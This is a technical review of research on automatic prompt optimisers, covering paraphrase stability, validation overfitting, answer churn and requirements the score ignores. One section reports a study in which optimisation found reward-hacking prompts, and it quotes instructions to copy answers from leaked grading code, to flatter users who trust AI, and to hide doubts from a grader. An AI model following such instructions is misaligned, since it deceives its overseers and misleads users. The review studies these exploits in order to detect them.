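
The search stops after a fixed number of rounds or after several rounds without improvement. ProTeGi learns only from wrong answers, but this optimiser can also learn from a correct answer that changes when the prompt is reworded.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared this joint search with an accuracy-only version, using three models and three random seeds. Each figure is an average over the seeds:

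| Task | Model | Accuracy, accuracy-only → joint | Flip rate, accuracy-only → joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% → 78.7% | 7.8% → 4.7% |
| Applicability | Llama-4 Maverick | 63.3% → 52.7% | 30.9% → 3.6% |
| Applicability | GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3% → 64.7% | 24.9% → 24.2% |
| Correctness | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0% → 65.3% | 8.9% → 1.8% |
| Correctness | Llama-4 Maverick | 60.7% → 57.3% | 22.9% → 16.9% |
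| Correctness | GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0% → 53.3% | 45.3% → 26.2% |
| MS subtype | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% → 84.0% | 7.3% → 8.2% |
| MS subtype | Llama-4 Maverick | 76.7% → 68.0% | 22.0% → 19.6% |
| MS subtype | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3% → 88.0% | 17.1% → 15.6% |

Joint search had a lower flip rate than accuracy-only search in eight of the nine pairs, and lower accuracy in seven. Kolbeinsson and colleagues give no overall averages, but the unweighted mean flip rate across the pairs is 20.8% for accuracy-only search and 13.4% for joint search, and mean accuracy is 71.7% and 68.0% respectively. On average, joint search reduced the flip rate by 7.4 points and accuracy by 3.7 points.

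Maverick's applicability result has a large effect on these averages. Without it, joint search reduced the flip rate by 4.9 points and accuracy by 2.8 points. The trade-off varied widely. On correctness, Haiku's flip rate fell by 7.1 points and its accuracy by 2.7, while on MS subtype, Maverick's flip rate fell by 2.4 points and its accuracy by 8.7.

With equal weights, joint search should select the prompt with the highest accuracy minus flip rate. Yet the accuracy-only prompts scored higher on this measure in three of the nine pairs, narrowly for Haiku on applicability and MS subtype and by 6.3 points for Maverick on MS subtype. A better search might find a more favourable trade-off between accuracy and stability.

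The table leaves out the starting prompts, so it doesn't show whether accuracy-only search made prompts more or less stable. In Kolbeinsson and colleagues' charts of Haiku's runs from one seed, accuracy-only search tended to improve accuracy without much change in the flip rate. This suggests that the search had little effect on stability, but one seed of one model is not enough to establish that.

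### A prompt that always gets the same answer

The largest gain in stability may be a failure. Maverick's flip rate on applicability fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy fell to 52.7%. The average and standard deviation imply that the three final prompts got 26, 26 and 27 of the 50 questions right, which is close to guessing on a yes-or-no task.

If half the correct answers are "Yes", a prompt that makes the model answer "Yes" to everything has an accuracy of 50% and a flip rate of zero, so its accuracy minus its flip rate is 50 points. Maverick's accuracy-only prompts scored 32.4 points on this measure, so the joint objective would rank the useless prompt above them.

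If half the labels were "Yes", always answering "Yes" would beat the results of both searches for Maverick and GPT-OSS-20B on both yes-or-no tasks. Kolbeinsson and colleagues don't report how many of the labels or the models' answers were "Yes", so we can't tell whether the joint search moved towards a prompt that makes the model always answer "Yes". Maverick's flip rate was slightly above zero, so at least some of its answers still varied.

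An optimiser can avoid this problem by maximising mean or worst-case accuracy over the paraphrases. A constant answer would score only 50% on either measure, so any prompt that stayed reasonably accurate under rewording would beat it. The optimiser could also set a minimum accuracy and look for the most stable prompt above it.

### Fifty examples, used twice

Each comparison used a fixed set of 50 examples. An accuracy of 70% on 50 examples has a standard error of about 6.5 points, and repeating the search with different seeds on the same examples doesn't remove that uncertainty. The comparison between the two searches is somewhat more precise because both used the same examples, but an accuracy difference of 3.7 points amounts to only about two answers.

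Kolbeinsson and colleagues seem to have used the same 50 examples to choose the prompts and to report the results, since they describe no separate test set. They say they don't use MedAlign for tuning, because its creators released it only for testing, but their optimiser selects prompts by how well they score on MedAlign.

The same 50 questions were used to choose the prompts and to compare them, which gives each search an advantage on the measure it optimised. Accuracy-only search can pick prompts that happen to do well on these questions, and joint search can pick prompts that happen to flip few of the answers. On new questions, joint search would probably lose less accuracy and gain less stability.

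The optimiser model also sees the failed examples, so it can write rules that fit them. On a legal task in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), an optimiser raised GPT-5's score from 44 to 47 out of 64 when the researchers held out the test questions, and to 61 when they supplied those questions as feedback. The clinical prompts show no sign of memorisation on that scale, since even the accuracy-only search reached only 58% on one task.

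The clinical experiment also does not control for answers that change when the same prompt is rerun. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, rerunning an unchanged prompt altered one of GPT-4o-mini's 42 outcomes, while editing the prompt altered ten. If reruns changed a similar share of the clinical answers, about 2%, they could account for most of Haiku's 1.8% flip rate on correctness but very little of Maverick's 30.9%.

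### Is the trade worth making?

Joint search reduces accuracy without benefiting teams that never reword their prompts. Teams that do reword them need to know how accurate the paraphrases are, but Kolbeinsson and colleagues don't report this. Flip rates don't measure accuracy, because a changed answer on a yes-or-no task may have gone from wrong to right.

If right and wrong answers are equally likely to change, the expected accuracy of the paraphrases is

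r = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

where a is accuracy under the original wording and f is the flip rate. For Maverick on applicability, this gives 55.1% after accuracy-only search and 52.5% after joint search. The average over the six yes-or-no pairs is 60.3% after accuracy-only search and 59.5% after joint search. On this assumption, accuracy-only search would be slightly better even for a team that always used a paraphrase.

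The result reverses if every answer that changes goes from right to wrong. Accuracy on the paraphrases would then average 42.9% after accuracy-only search and 49.1% after joint search. The truth is probably in between, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues could find it by scoring the paraphrased answers they already have.

Consistency can also have some value apart from accuracy. If two hospital teams word a prompt differently and get different answers about the same patient, someone has to work out which is right. But the joint search is hard to justify if the teams agree only because it gives them the same wrong answer.

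### An early test of machine-written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) tested the stability of prompts from AutoPrompt, an early optimiser that used a model's gradients to choose individual words. These prompts were often nonsense. One for identifying a person's native language contained the string "neau optionally fluent!?traditional".

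Ishibashi and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a small model by today's standards, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Shuffling the words of AutoPrompt's prompts lowered average accuracy on the CommitmentBank dataset from 68.3% to 54.2%, while shuffling a hand-written prompt lowered it only from 95.1% to 92.7%. Deleting the last seven of AutoPrompt's ten words reduced accuracy to 51.3%.

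On MNLI, a larger dataset, the contrast nearly disappeared. Shuffling reduced accuracy by about a tenth for both kinds of prompt, from 37.7% to 34.3% for AutoPrompt and from 65.5% to 59.3% for the hand-written prompt. AutoPrompt had little accuracy to lose, because guessing among the three answers would score about 33%.

The comparison also favours the hand-written prompt because Ishibashi and colleagues trained the whole model with it, whereas AutoPrompt left the model unchanged. The trained model still scored 94.6% on CommitmentBank with every word of the prompt deleted, so its accuracy barely depended on the prompt.

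The experiment shows that optimised prompts can be unstable, but it is weak evidence about current optimisers. It tested shuffling and deletion rather than paraphrasing, which isn't possible with AutoPrompt's nonsensical prompts. ProTeGi and its successors write ordinary sentences, which people can reword and which may be less fragile.

### The missing test of current optimisers

There appears to be no published experiment that paraphrases the finished prompts of ProTeGi, MIPROv2 or GEPA and measures how their accuracy or answers change. The published results for TARE, which scores paraphrases during its search, don't include such a test either. Several studies come close:

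- *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* tests shortened versions of GEPA prompts. But the 2026 paper plots only the versions with the best combinations of length and validation score, so it doesn't show how much a typical shortened version loses.
- *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to improve Qwen3-8B's noughts and crosses. Against one opponent, the model followed 96 different paths in 200 games with its original prompt, but only six with GEPA's. It became stronger and more predictable, but nobody reworded the prompt.
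- *Beyond the Answer* (2026) moved GEPA prompts to other models. A prompt that performed very well on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than a hand-written one on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both algebra and graduate-level science questions. This tests a change of model, with the wording fixed.

Accuracy-only search may not damage everything it leaves out. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on tasks with extra requirements, such as citing sources. On HotpotQA, the share of answers with valid citations fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points. Most of the drop occurred because the new prompts encouraged the model to reason before answering, and many responses hit a 200-token limit first. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the quality of the content fell by less than one point. A test of paraphrases should likewise look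 for the cause of any failure, since a longer limit or a better parser may fix it.

### How both findings can hold

An answer can change between two wordings only if at least one of them gets the question wrong. The flip rate therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If both wordings are 98% accurate, at most 4% of the answers can differ, but if both are 70% accurate, up to 60% can. High accuracy guarantees stability on an easy task, where every wording does well, but on a harder task prompts can still differ on many answers.

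These invented figures show how the two patterns can occur together:

| Task | Prompt A: accuracy, flip rate | Prompt B: accuracy, flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96%, 3% | 95%, 2% |
| Medium | 84%, 20% | 83%, 9% |
| Hard | 67%, 38% | 66%, 22% |

Across tasks, higher accuracy goes with a lower flip rate, as Xie and colleagues found, but within each task the slightly more accurate prompt is less stable. A search that optimises only accuracy would choose prompt A every time, gaining one point of accuracy but losing a good deal of stability on the harder tasks.

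The guarantee for very accurate prompts also depends on the paraphrases being accurate. A prompt that scores 98% as written could have a paraphrase that scores 60%, and an accuracy-only search would not detect this.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would compare prompts for the same task and measure their stability on questions and paraphrases that played no part in the search:

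1. Choose several tasks on which current models still make errors, and use both a strong model and a cheap one.
2. Run ProTeGi, MIPROv2 and GEPA ten times each on every task. Keep the seed prompt and a sample of rejected candidates as well as the winners.
3. Run a version of each optimiser that also scores paraphrases, with the same total number of model calls.
4. Have a model that took no part in the search write 20 paraphrases of each prompt. Ask people who don't know where the prompts came from to reject any that change the task.
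5. Run the prompts and their paraphrases on 1,000 new questions, and run each original prompt three more times as a control.
6. Report accuracy under the original wording, mean and worst-case accuracy over the paraphrases, and the flip rate with and without paraphrasing. Count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

The paraphrases need to change a similar share of each prompt. GEPA can turn one sentence into a page of instructions, and rewording one sentence of that page is a much milder test than rewording an entire short prompt. Any worked examples should stay the same throughout, so the test measures the effect of the instructions.

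To get the worst-case figure, researchers should use half of the questions to pick the worst paraphrase and the other half to score it, a split like the one in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*.

The final measurements would be affordable. For one task and one model, testing the seed prompt and the 30 winning prompts from accuracy-only search would take 744,000 calls. At the GPT-OSS-120B prices that Büssing and colleagues used, this would cost about $160, assuming 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per call. Running the searches and testing the rejected candidates and the prompts from the modified optimisers would add to this cost.

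If the accuracy-only winners lost no more accuracy under paraphrase than the seed prompt and the rejected candidates, there would be little reason to score stability during the search. If they lost more, they would next be compared with the prompts from the modified optimisers. Those prompts would need higher average accuracy over the new paraphrases, not just a lower flip rate, to justify the extra scoring.

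## What the reported accuracy gains measure and miss

A higher accuracy score can mislead a team even if nobody rewords the prompt. The gain may come from trying many prompts and keeping the best, however they were written. The new prompt may produce wrong answers where the old one was right, fail a requirement that nobody scored, or gain points through a flaw in the scoring. Any of these problems could matter more than paraphrase stability to a company that runs its saved prompt verbatim.

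### How much a simple search achieves

To find out how much of an optimiser's gain comes simply from testing many candidates and keeping the best, Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, built a control called Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), based on APE. It works as follows:

1. Draw a few training examples at random.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a prompt.
3. Score the prompt on a small, fixed set of validation questions.
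4. Keep the prompt if it beats the best one so far, and repeat.

The model that writes the prompts gets no information about errors and never revises an earlier prompt. The November 2026 audit compared this procedure with GEPA and MIPROv2 on six tasks. These are the test scores with GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | DCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need two articles) | 36.1% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 59.0% |
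| HoVer (checking claims against several articles) | 40.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 48.1% | 51.2% | 49.8% | 51.5% |
| PUPA (removing private details from requests) | 80.8% | 83.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8% | 57.3% | 64.2% | 59.5% |
| Average | 50.2% | 56.9% | 61.1% | 61.1% |

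DCPS, a simple search, matched GEPA's average with 1,761 rollouts per task instead of 3,936, and cost $7.70 instead of $11.34. With Qwen3 8B, the average rose from 51.1% to 62.5% under GEPA and to 62.1% under DCPS, so DCPS achieved about 96% of GEPA's gain. GEPA's prompts had three to six times as many tokens as those from DCPS.

GEPA kept an advantage on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math with both models, and on AIME with Qwen3 8B. On HotpotQA, a wrong answer can result from a poor search query several steps earlier, and GEPA's execution traces can show where the run went wrong. When Chen gave DCPS six times as many rollouts on this task, it came close to GEPA with GPT-4.1 Mini (63.7%) but did not improve with Qwen3 8B. This would be expected if the traces help, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of GEPA's other parts.

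The exact tie on GPT-4.1 Mini depends on a rerun. DCPS scored only 45.7% on HoVer with 620 rollouts, so Chen reran it with 7,068, about as many as GEPA had, and used that result in the main comparison. With the first result, DCPS would average 59.6% and achieve 86% of GEPA's gain. Each figure comes from a single run, so the audit doesn't establish which method is better. Still, it makes it hard to attribute most of GEPA's average gain to reflection and Pareto selection.

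A second comparison isolates the effect of training more cleanly. StablePrompt uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes its prompts, and Chen removed only that training. Average accuracy on two groups of classification tasks changed by no more than 0.4 points. The trained version scored 2.3 points higher on a set of text-generation tasks and 1.8 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing the training cut the cost of the classification runs by about two thirds, but only because the untrained version fits on a cheaper graphics card, and the runs took slightly longer.

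### Gains that don't reach new questions

When a search keeps the best-scoring of many prompts, that prompt's score overstates its accuracy, so *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* subtracts the gain expected by chance. *SPLICE* (2026) contains an extreme case on SST-5, a test of sentiment in film reviews. Its search raised accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9% on the validation questions, but nearly all of that gain came from fitting noise, since accuracy on the test questions rose only from 56.2% to 56.3%.

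Chen found much larger gaps between validation and test scores. The winning DCPS prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 96.7% on IFBench's validation questions and 51.5% on its test questions. On AIME, the scores were 80.0% and 48.0%. Luck in selecting the highest-scoring prompt, which Chen describes as a winner's curse, explains only part of these gaps. The IFBench search appears to have tried 20 prompts on 30 questions. If every prompt had a true accuracy of 51.5%, the best of the 20 would typically score about 17 points too high, but the gap was 45 points. For AIME, with 15 questions, luck could account for about 24 of the 32 points. The validation questions were probably also easier.

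A larger search can also make the final prompt worse. When Chen tripled the number of rollouts on LiveBench-Math, validation accuracy rose but test accuracy fell.

A researcher has to measure the gain over the seed prompt on both the validation and test sets to separate lucky selection from easy questions. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, from October 2026, does this for an optimiser that uses GPT-5 to revise prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. In the 17 runs that returned a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 points on the test questions. The test gain was about 66% of the validation gain, although the figure in the paper's conclusion is 61%. Excluding MMLU, accuracy rose by 15.0 points on validation and 8.9 on test. The optimiser model also received the validation questions, so the test gain may be smaller partly because the revised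 prompts contain rules that fit those questions too closely.

### Answers fixed and answers broken

A real gain on new questions can still include many losses. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* counts the test questions that the new prompt fixes (R) and the ones it breaks (G). From these it computes

net change = R − G

churn = R + G

Accuracy depends only on the net change. These are five of the nine combinations of task and model:

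| Task | Task model | Accuracy, before → after | Fixed | Broken | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% → 69.4% | 8 | 9 | 17 of 49 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 71.4% → 73.5% | 7 | 6 | 13 of 49 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.9% → 66.7% | 12 | 2 | 14 of 42 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.7% → 71.1% | 10 | 0 | 10 of 38 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 75.1% → 77.2% | 31 | 23 | 54 of 393 |

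The hearsay task is to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. With GPT-4o-mini, 17 outcomes changed, for a net loss of one. In five of the nine combinations, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change. Most of these changes probably come from the new prompts, because rerunning an unchanged prompt altered only one of 42 outcomes.

The counts also let a reader judge whether a gain could be luck, which the two accuracy figures alone do not. If the new prompt were no better than the old one, each changed outcome would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, and the net change would have a standard deviation of √(R + G). That is 7.3 questions on MMLU, where a net gain of eight could easily be luck, and 3.2 questions on PUPA, where a net gain of ten is hard to explain by chance.

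*p1* (2026) helps explain why churn can be so high. An instruction that helps with one question may hurt with another, and averaging over a large, varied set of questions makes different prompts look more and more alike. Two prompts with almost the same accuracy may therefore suit different questions.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* also tested telling the optimiser model which answers its last edit had fixed or broken. On the hearsay task, this reduced churn from 5.2 to 3.1 of the 25 training questions per round, but test accuracy fell by more than five points with or without it.

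On a yes-or-no task such as hearsay, an outcome changes only if the answer does, so switching from the seed to the optimised prompt changed 35% of GPT-4o-mini's answers. In the clinical experiments of Kolbeinsson and colleagues, paraphrasing the accuracy-only prompts changed between 7% and 45% of answers. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but adopting an optimised prompt can evidently change as many answers as rewording one. A team that needs consistent answers has reason to check the effects of both.

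### Which edits help which tasks

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns in the edits that optimisers make to prompts. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2 runs with five language models and 11 benchmarks. For each pair, they recorded the change in accuracy and used GPT-4o and simple text searches to describe the edit.

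They then compared edits that added a given feature with edits that did not. A plain comparison would be misleading, because an optimiser may be more likely to add warnings to a prompt that is already struggling. Gong and Wen therefore weighted the edits so that both groups started from similar prompts, as far as they could measure. After correction for the number of comparisons, four differences remained:

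| What the edit added | Kind of task | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential, such as joining the last letters of words | +6.2 points |
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential | −6.0 points |
| General directives such as "make sure to" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points |
| Demands to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

A plausible explanation for the logic result is that a model told to be brief may skip reasoning it needs. The arithmetic result is less reliable. Before weighting, the difference was 27.7 points on MultiArith but only 1.9 points on GSM8K. Accuracy on these tasks also started at about 97%, so it had far more room to fall than to rise.

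Gong and Wen's finding about irrelevant material conflicts with their results on prompt length. They use word count as a stand-in for irrelevant material, but on sequential tasks, edits that lengthened the prompt did 9.7 points better than those that did not. Longer prompts may contain more useful content as well as more clutter, which would make word count a poor measure of irrelevant material.

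All four findings are associations and may not be causal, because one edit often changes several features at once and weighting can't correct for unmeasured causes. Engineers can test them as hypotheses, for example by deleting the general directives from an arithmetic prompt and running it again. The findings also suggest that an average gain across benchmarks is a poor predictor of what an optimiser will do for a particular task.

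### The preregistered test of unscored requirements

A prompt usually contains requirements that the metric doesn't measure. Han and Kim wrote a starting prompt for HotpotQA with four requirements: return only a JSON object (a format that programs can read), cite the paragraphs that support the answer, reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain the answer, and use no more than 20 words. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad then rewrote the prompt to maximise exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions.

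Han and Kim expected optimisation to damage the requirements it did not score. They fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs, and they checked every requirement with ordinary code instead of a language model. For each requirement, they counted the violations the new prompt introduced, subtracted the ones it repaired, and divided by the number of test questions.

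In the first results, exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, while citation validity fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points, depending on the optimiser. More answers also exceeded the length limit, and the model more often failed to flag unanswerable questions.

But Han and Kim noticed that the three kinds of failure rose and fell together, which suggested a common cause. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from responses with no readable JSON object. Han and Kim had decided in advance to count such a response as violating every content requirement, so a single fault appeared as several. The optimised prompts had led the model to write out its reasoning first, and every unreadable response reached the experiment's 200-token limit as a result.

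They then ran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

| Measure | Token limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Unreadable responses | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Unreadable responses | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net loss in citation validity, in points | 200 | | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
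| Net loss in citation validity, in points | 1,024 | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

When answers could be longer than 200 tokens, citations became slightly better than under the starting prompt, and the other two content requirements changed by half a point or less. MIPROv2 went from the least accurate of the three optimisers to the most accurate. The optimisers had selected these prompts even under the 200-token limit, because more correct answers were gained than were lost to truncation.

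The results did not support the broad hypothesis that optimising one measure generally erodes the others. They showed a narrower problem with the output format. Even with the higher limit, the model wrote reasoning before the JSON object in 26% to 62% of responses under the optimised prompts, compared with 2.7% under the starting prompt. The starting prompt also broke the format rule on most questions, but mainly by putting the object in a code block, which a parser can easily remove. The optimisers had rarely deleted the requirements, and the key phrase was still present in 61 of 63 cases across HotpotQA and a second question-answering task, SQuAD 2.0.

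Whether the extra reasoning does harm depends on the system that reads the output. A strict parser would reject all of these responses, while a tolerant one would benefit from the more accurate answers. With so few runs, the study could reliably detect only net losses of about 15 points or more, so it could have missed smaller losses of content.

Adding the requirements to the objective did not easily fix the problem. In a further experiment, any response that violated a requirement scored zero during the search. The share of GEPA's responses containing only valid JSON rose from 19% to 74%, but exact match fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. TextGrad lost 14 points, and MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt. A second safeguard rejected any finished prompt that increased violations on the validation questions. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 candidates, including prompts whose only serious fault was needing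 a higher token limit.

### Prompts that exploit a flawed score

Han and Kim's metric was incomplete, but it still scored correct answers above wrong ones. A metric can also reward the wrong behaviour, and an optimiser will then search for prompts that produce it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (November 2026) studies this with GEPA in three settings. In each, GEPA maximises a flawed score, the "proxy reward", while the "true reward" measures what the researchers want.

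- *Hinted MMLU.* Half of the multiple-choice questions come with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the proxy reward treats that answer as correct.
- *Targeted Sycophancy.* Users ask about delusional ideas. The proxy reward favours agreement if the user's history shows blind trust in AI, and a sensible reply if the user is sceptical.
- *Word Chain.* The model has to link two words through common phrases and then criticise its own solution. The grader reads the criticism, so a model can score higher by hiding its doubts.

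GEPA finds these exploits in the same way as it finds good advice, by keeping instructions that raise the score. These are results for the prompts with the highest proxy reward, with one of the six hint types standing for Hinted MMLU:

| Setting | Proxy reward | True reward | Exploit used when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU (leaked grading code) | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
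| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The prompts describe the exploits explicitly. The first prompt has the model look for grading code in the question and choose the answer found in that code "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". The Word Chain prompt includes "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer."

The researchers had explicitly asked for such strategies in all three settings, because the optimiser models seemed to avoid suggesting them. Without that request, GEPA still found the exploits in Hinted MMLU, but in each of the other two settings only one of nine runs produced a prompt that led to the exploit more than 60% of the time. The experiments therefore show that a search can exploit a flawed score, but they are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary search will.

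### What a prompt reveals that changed weights don't

For comparison, the researchers trained the same task model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the same flawed scores with reinforcement learning. This changes the model's weights, which nobody can read as instructions. The best available clue to what the model learned is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. A language model judged whether each prompt or chain of thought stated the exploit. These judgments, together with judgments of whether a response used an exploit, agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time.

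In Word Chain, prompts that GEPA found without encouragement to look for exploits stated the exploit in 32% of cases where the model used it, and prompts from searches that asked for exploits stated it in 93%. The trained models' chains of thought stated it in 1%. In Targeted Sycophancy, the chains of thought of the trained models that used the exploit most often stated it in 45% of cases, or perhaps 75% under a stricter check with a newer judge. The gap between prompts and chains of thought was smaller in Hinted MMLU, because this model tends to mention hints whether or not it follows them.

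A prompt also covers every input, so anyone who reads it learns the whole policy. The sycophancy prompt describes two groups of users, how to recognise each from their history, and what to say to each. But a tester who approached the trained model as a sceptical user would see only sensible replies and have little reason to suspect that trusting users got different ones.

Someone who finds a bad instruction in a prompt can delete it. A language model can also do this when given a description of the exploit. In Word Chain, this raised the average true reward from 0.39 to 0.49 and cut the exploit rate from 47% to 25%. When the model had only a general definition of cheating, the exploit rate barely changed, at 43%. It kept instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had not been told that users were asking for criticism. A human reviewer would also need to know the whole task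 to recognise such instructions as harmful.

Reading the prompt won't reveal every problem. The prompt may not mention a fault that the task model already has, and it can encourage an exploit indirectly. One prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy leaked answers more often. Reinforcement learning reached higher proxy rewards than any prompt in two of the three settings, so a prompt search may miss exploits that training would find.

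Scoring paraphrases would not prevent any of this. An instruction to copy the leaked answer may work just as well when reworded, and a stability objective would then reward it. Reading the finished prompt is a better safeguard. It would also have exposed the false claim that Web of Lies puzzles always have definite answers, which raised accuracy in Melcer and colleagues' experiments.

### What a report on an optimiser should include

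A reader needs five things to interpret a reported gain:

- **A simple control.** The report should compare the optimiser with a search such as DCPS, using the same models, data and number of calls. The gain over a seed prompt depends heavily on how bad the seed was.
- **Repeated runs.** Researchers should repeat the whole search, since testing one finished prompt several times doesn't show how much the searches vary. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* reports means and standard deviations over three runs for each combination of optimiser and model, and tests each gain against three runs of the baseline. Its 141 optimisation runs on chess puzzles and the accompanying evaluations cost about $800.
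- **Item-level changes.** The numbers of answers fixed and broken come from test results that the researchers already have. The only extra cost is a rerun of the seed prompt to measure noise.
- **Unscored requirements.** The report should check each requirement in the seed prompt separately, and count unreadable and truncated responses on their own. Code is the best judge where it can do the job. Singhal and colleagues relied on a language model alone to detect prompt hacking, and their 16 human raters often disagreed about how readable and maintainable the prompts were.
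- **Held-out paraphrases.** Someone should write these after the search has ended, so that the optimiser can't have adapted to them. The report should give accuracy under the paraphrases as well as the flip rate.

None of these five studies includes everything on the list:

| Study | Simple control | Repeated runs | Answers fixed and broken | Unscored requirements | Held-out paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
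| Chen | Yes | Only for StablePrompt | No | No | No |
| *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* | No | Only in one side experiment | Yes | No | No |
| Han and Kim | No | Three | For each requirement | Yes | No |
| *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* | No | Three | No | Yes, through the true reward | No |
| Kolbeinsson and colleagues | No | Three | No | No | Paraphrases, but on the examples used for the search |

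Until someone tests optimised prompts on held-out paraphrases, nobody can compare how much accuracy they lose from rewording with how much they lose from broken answers, truncated responses or a flawed score. One practical reason to address the other problems first is that they affect even teams that never reword their prompts.
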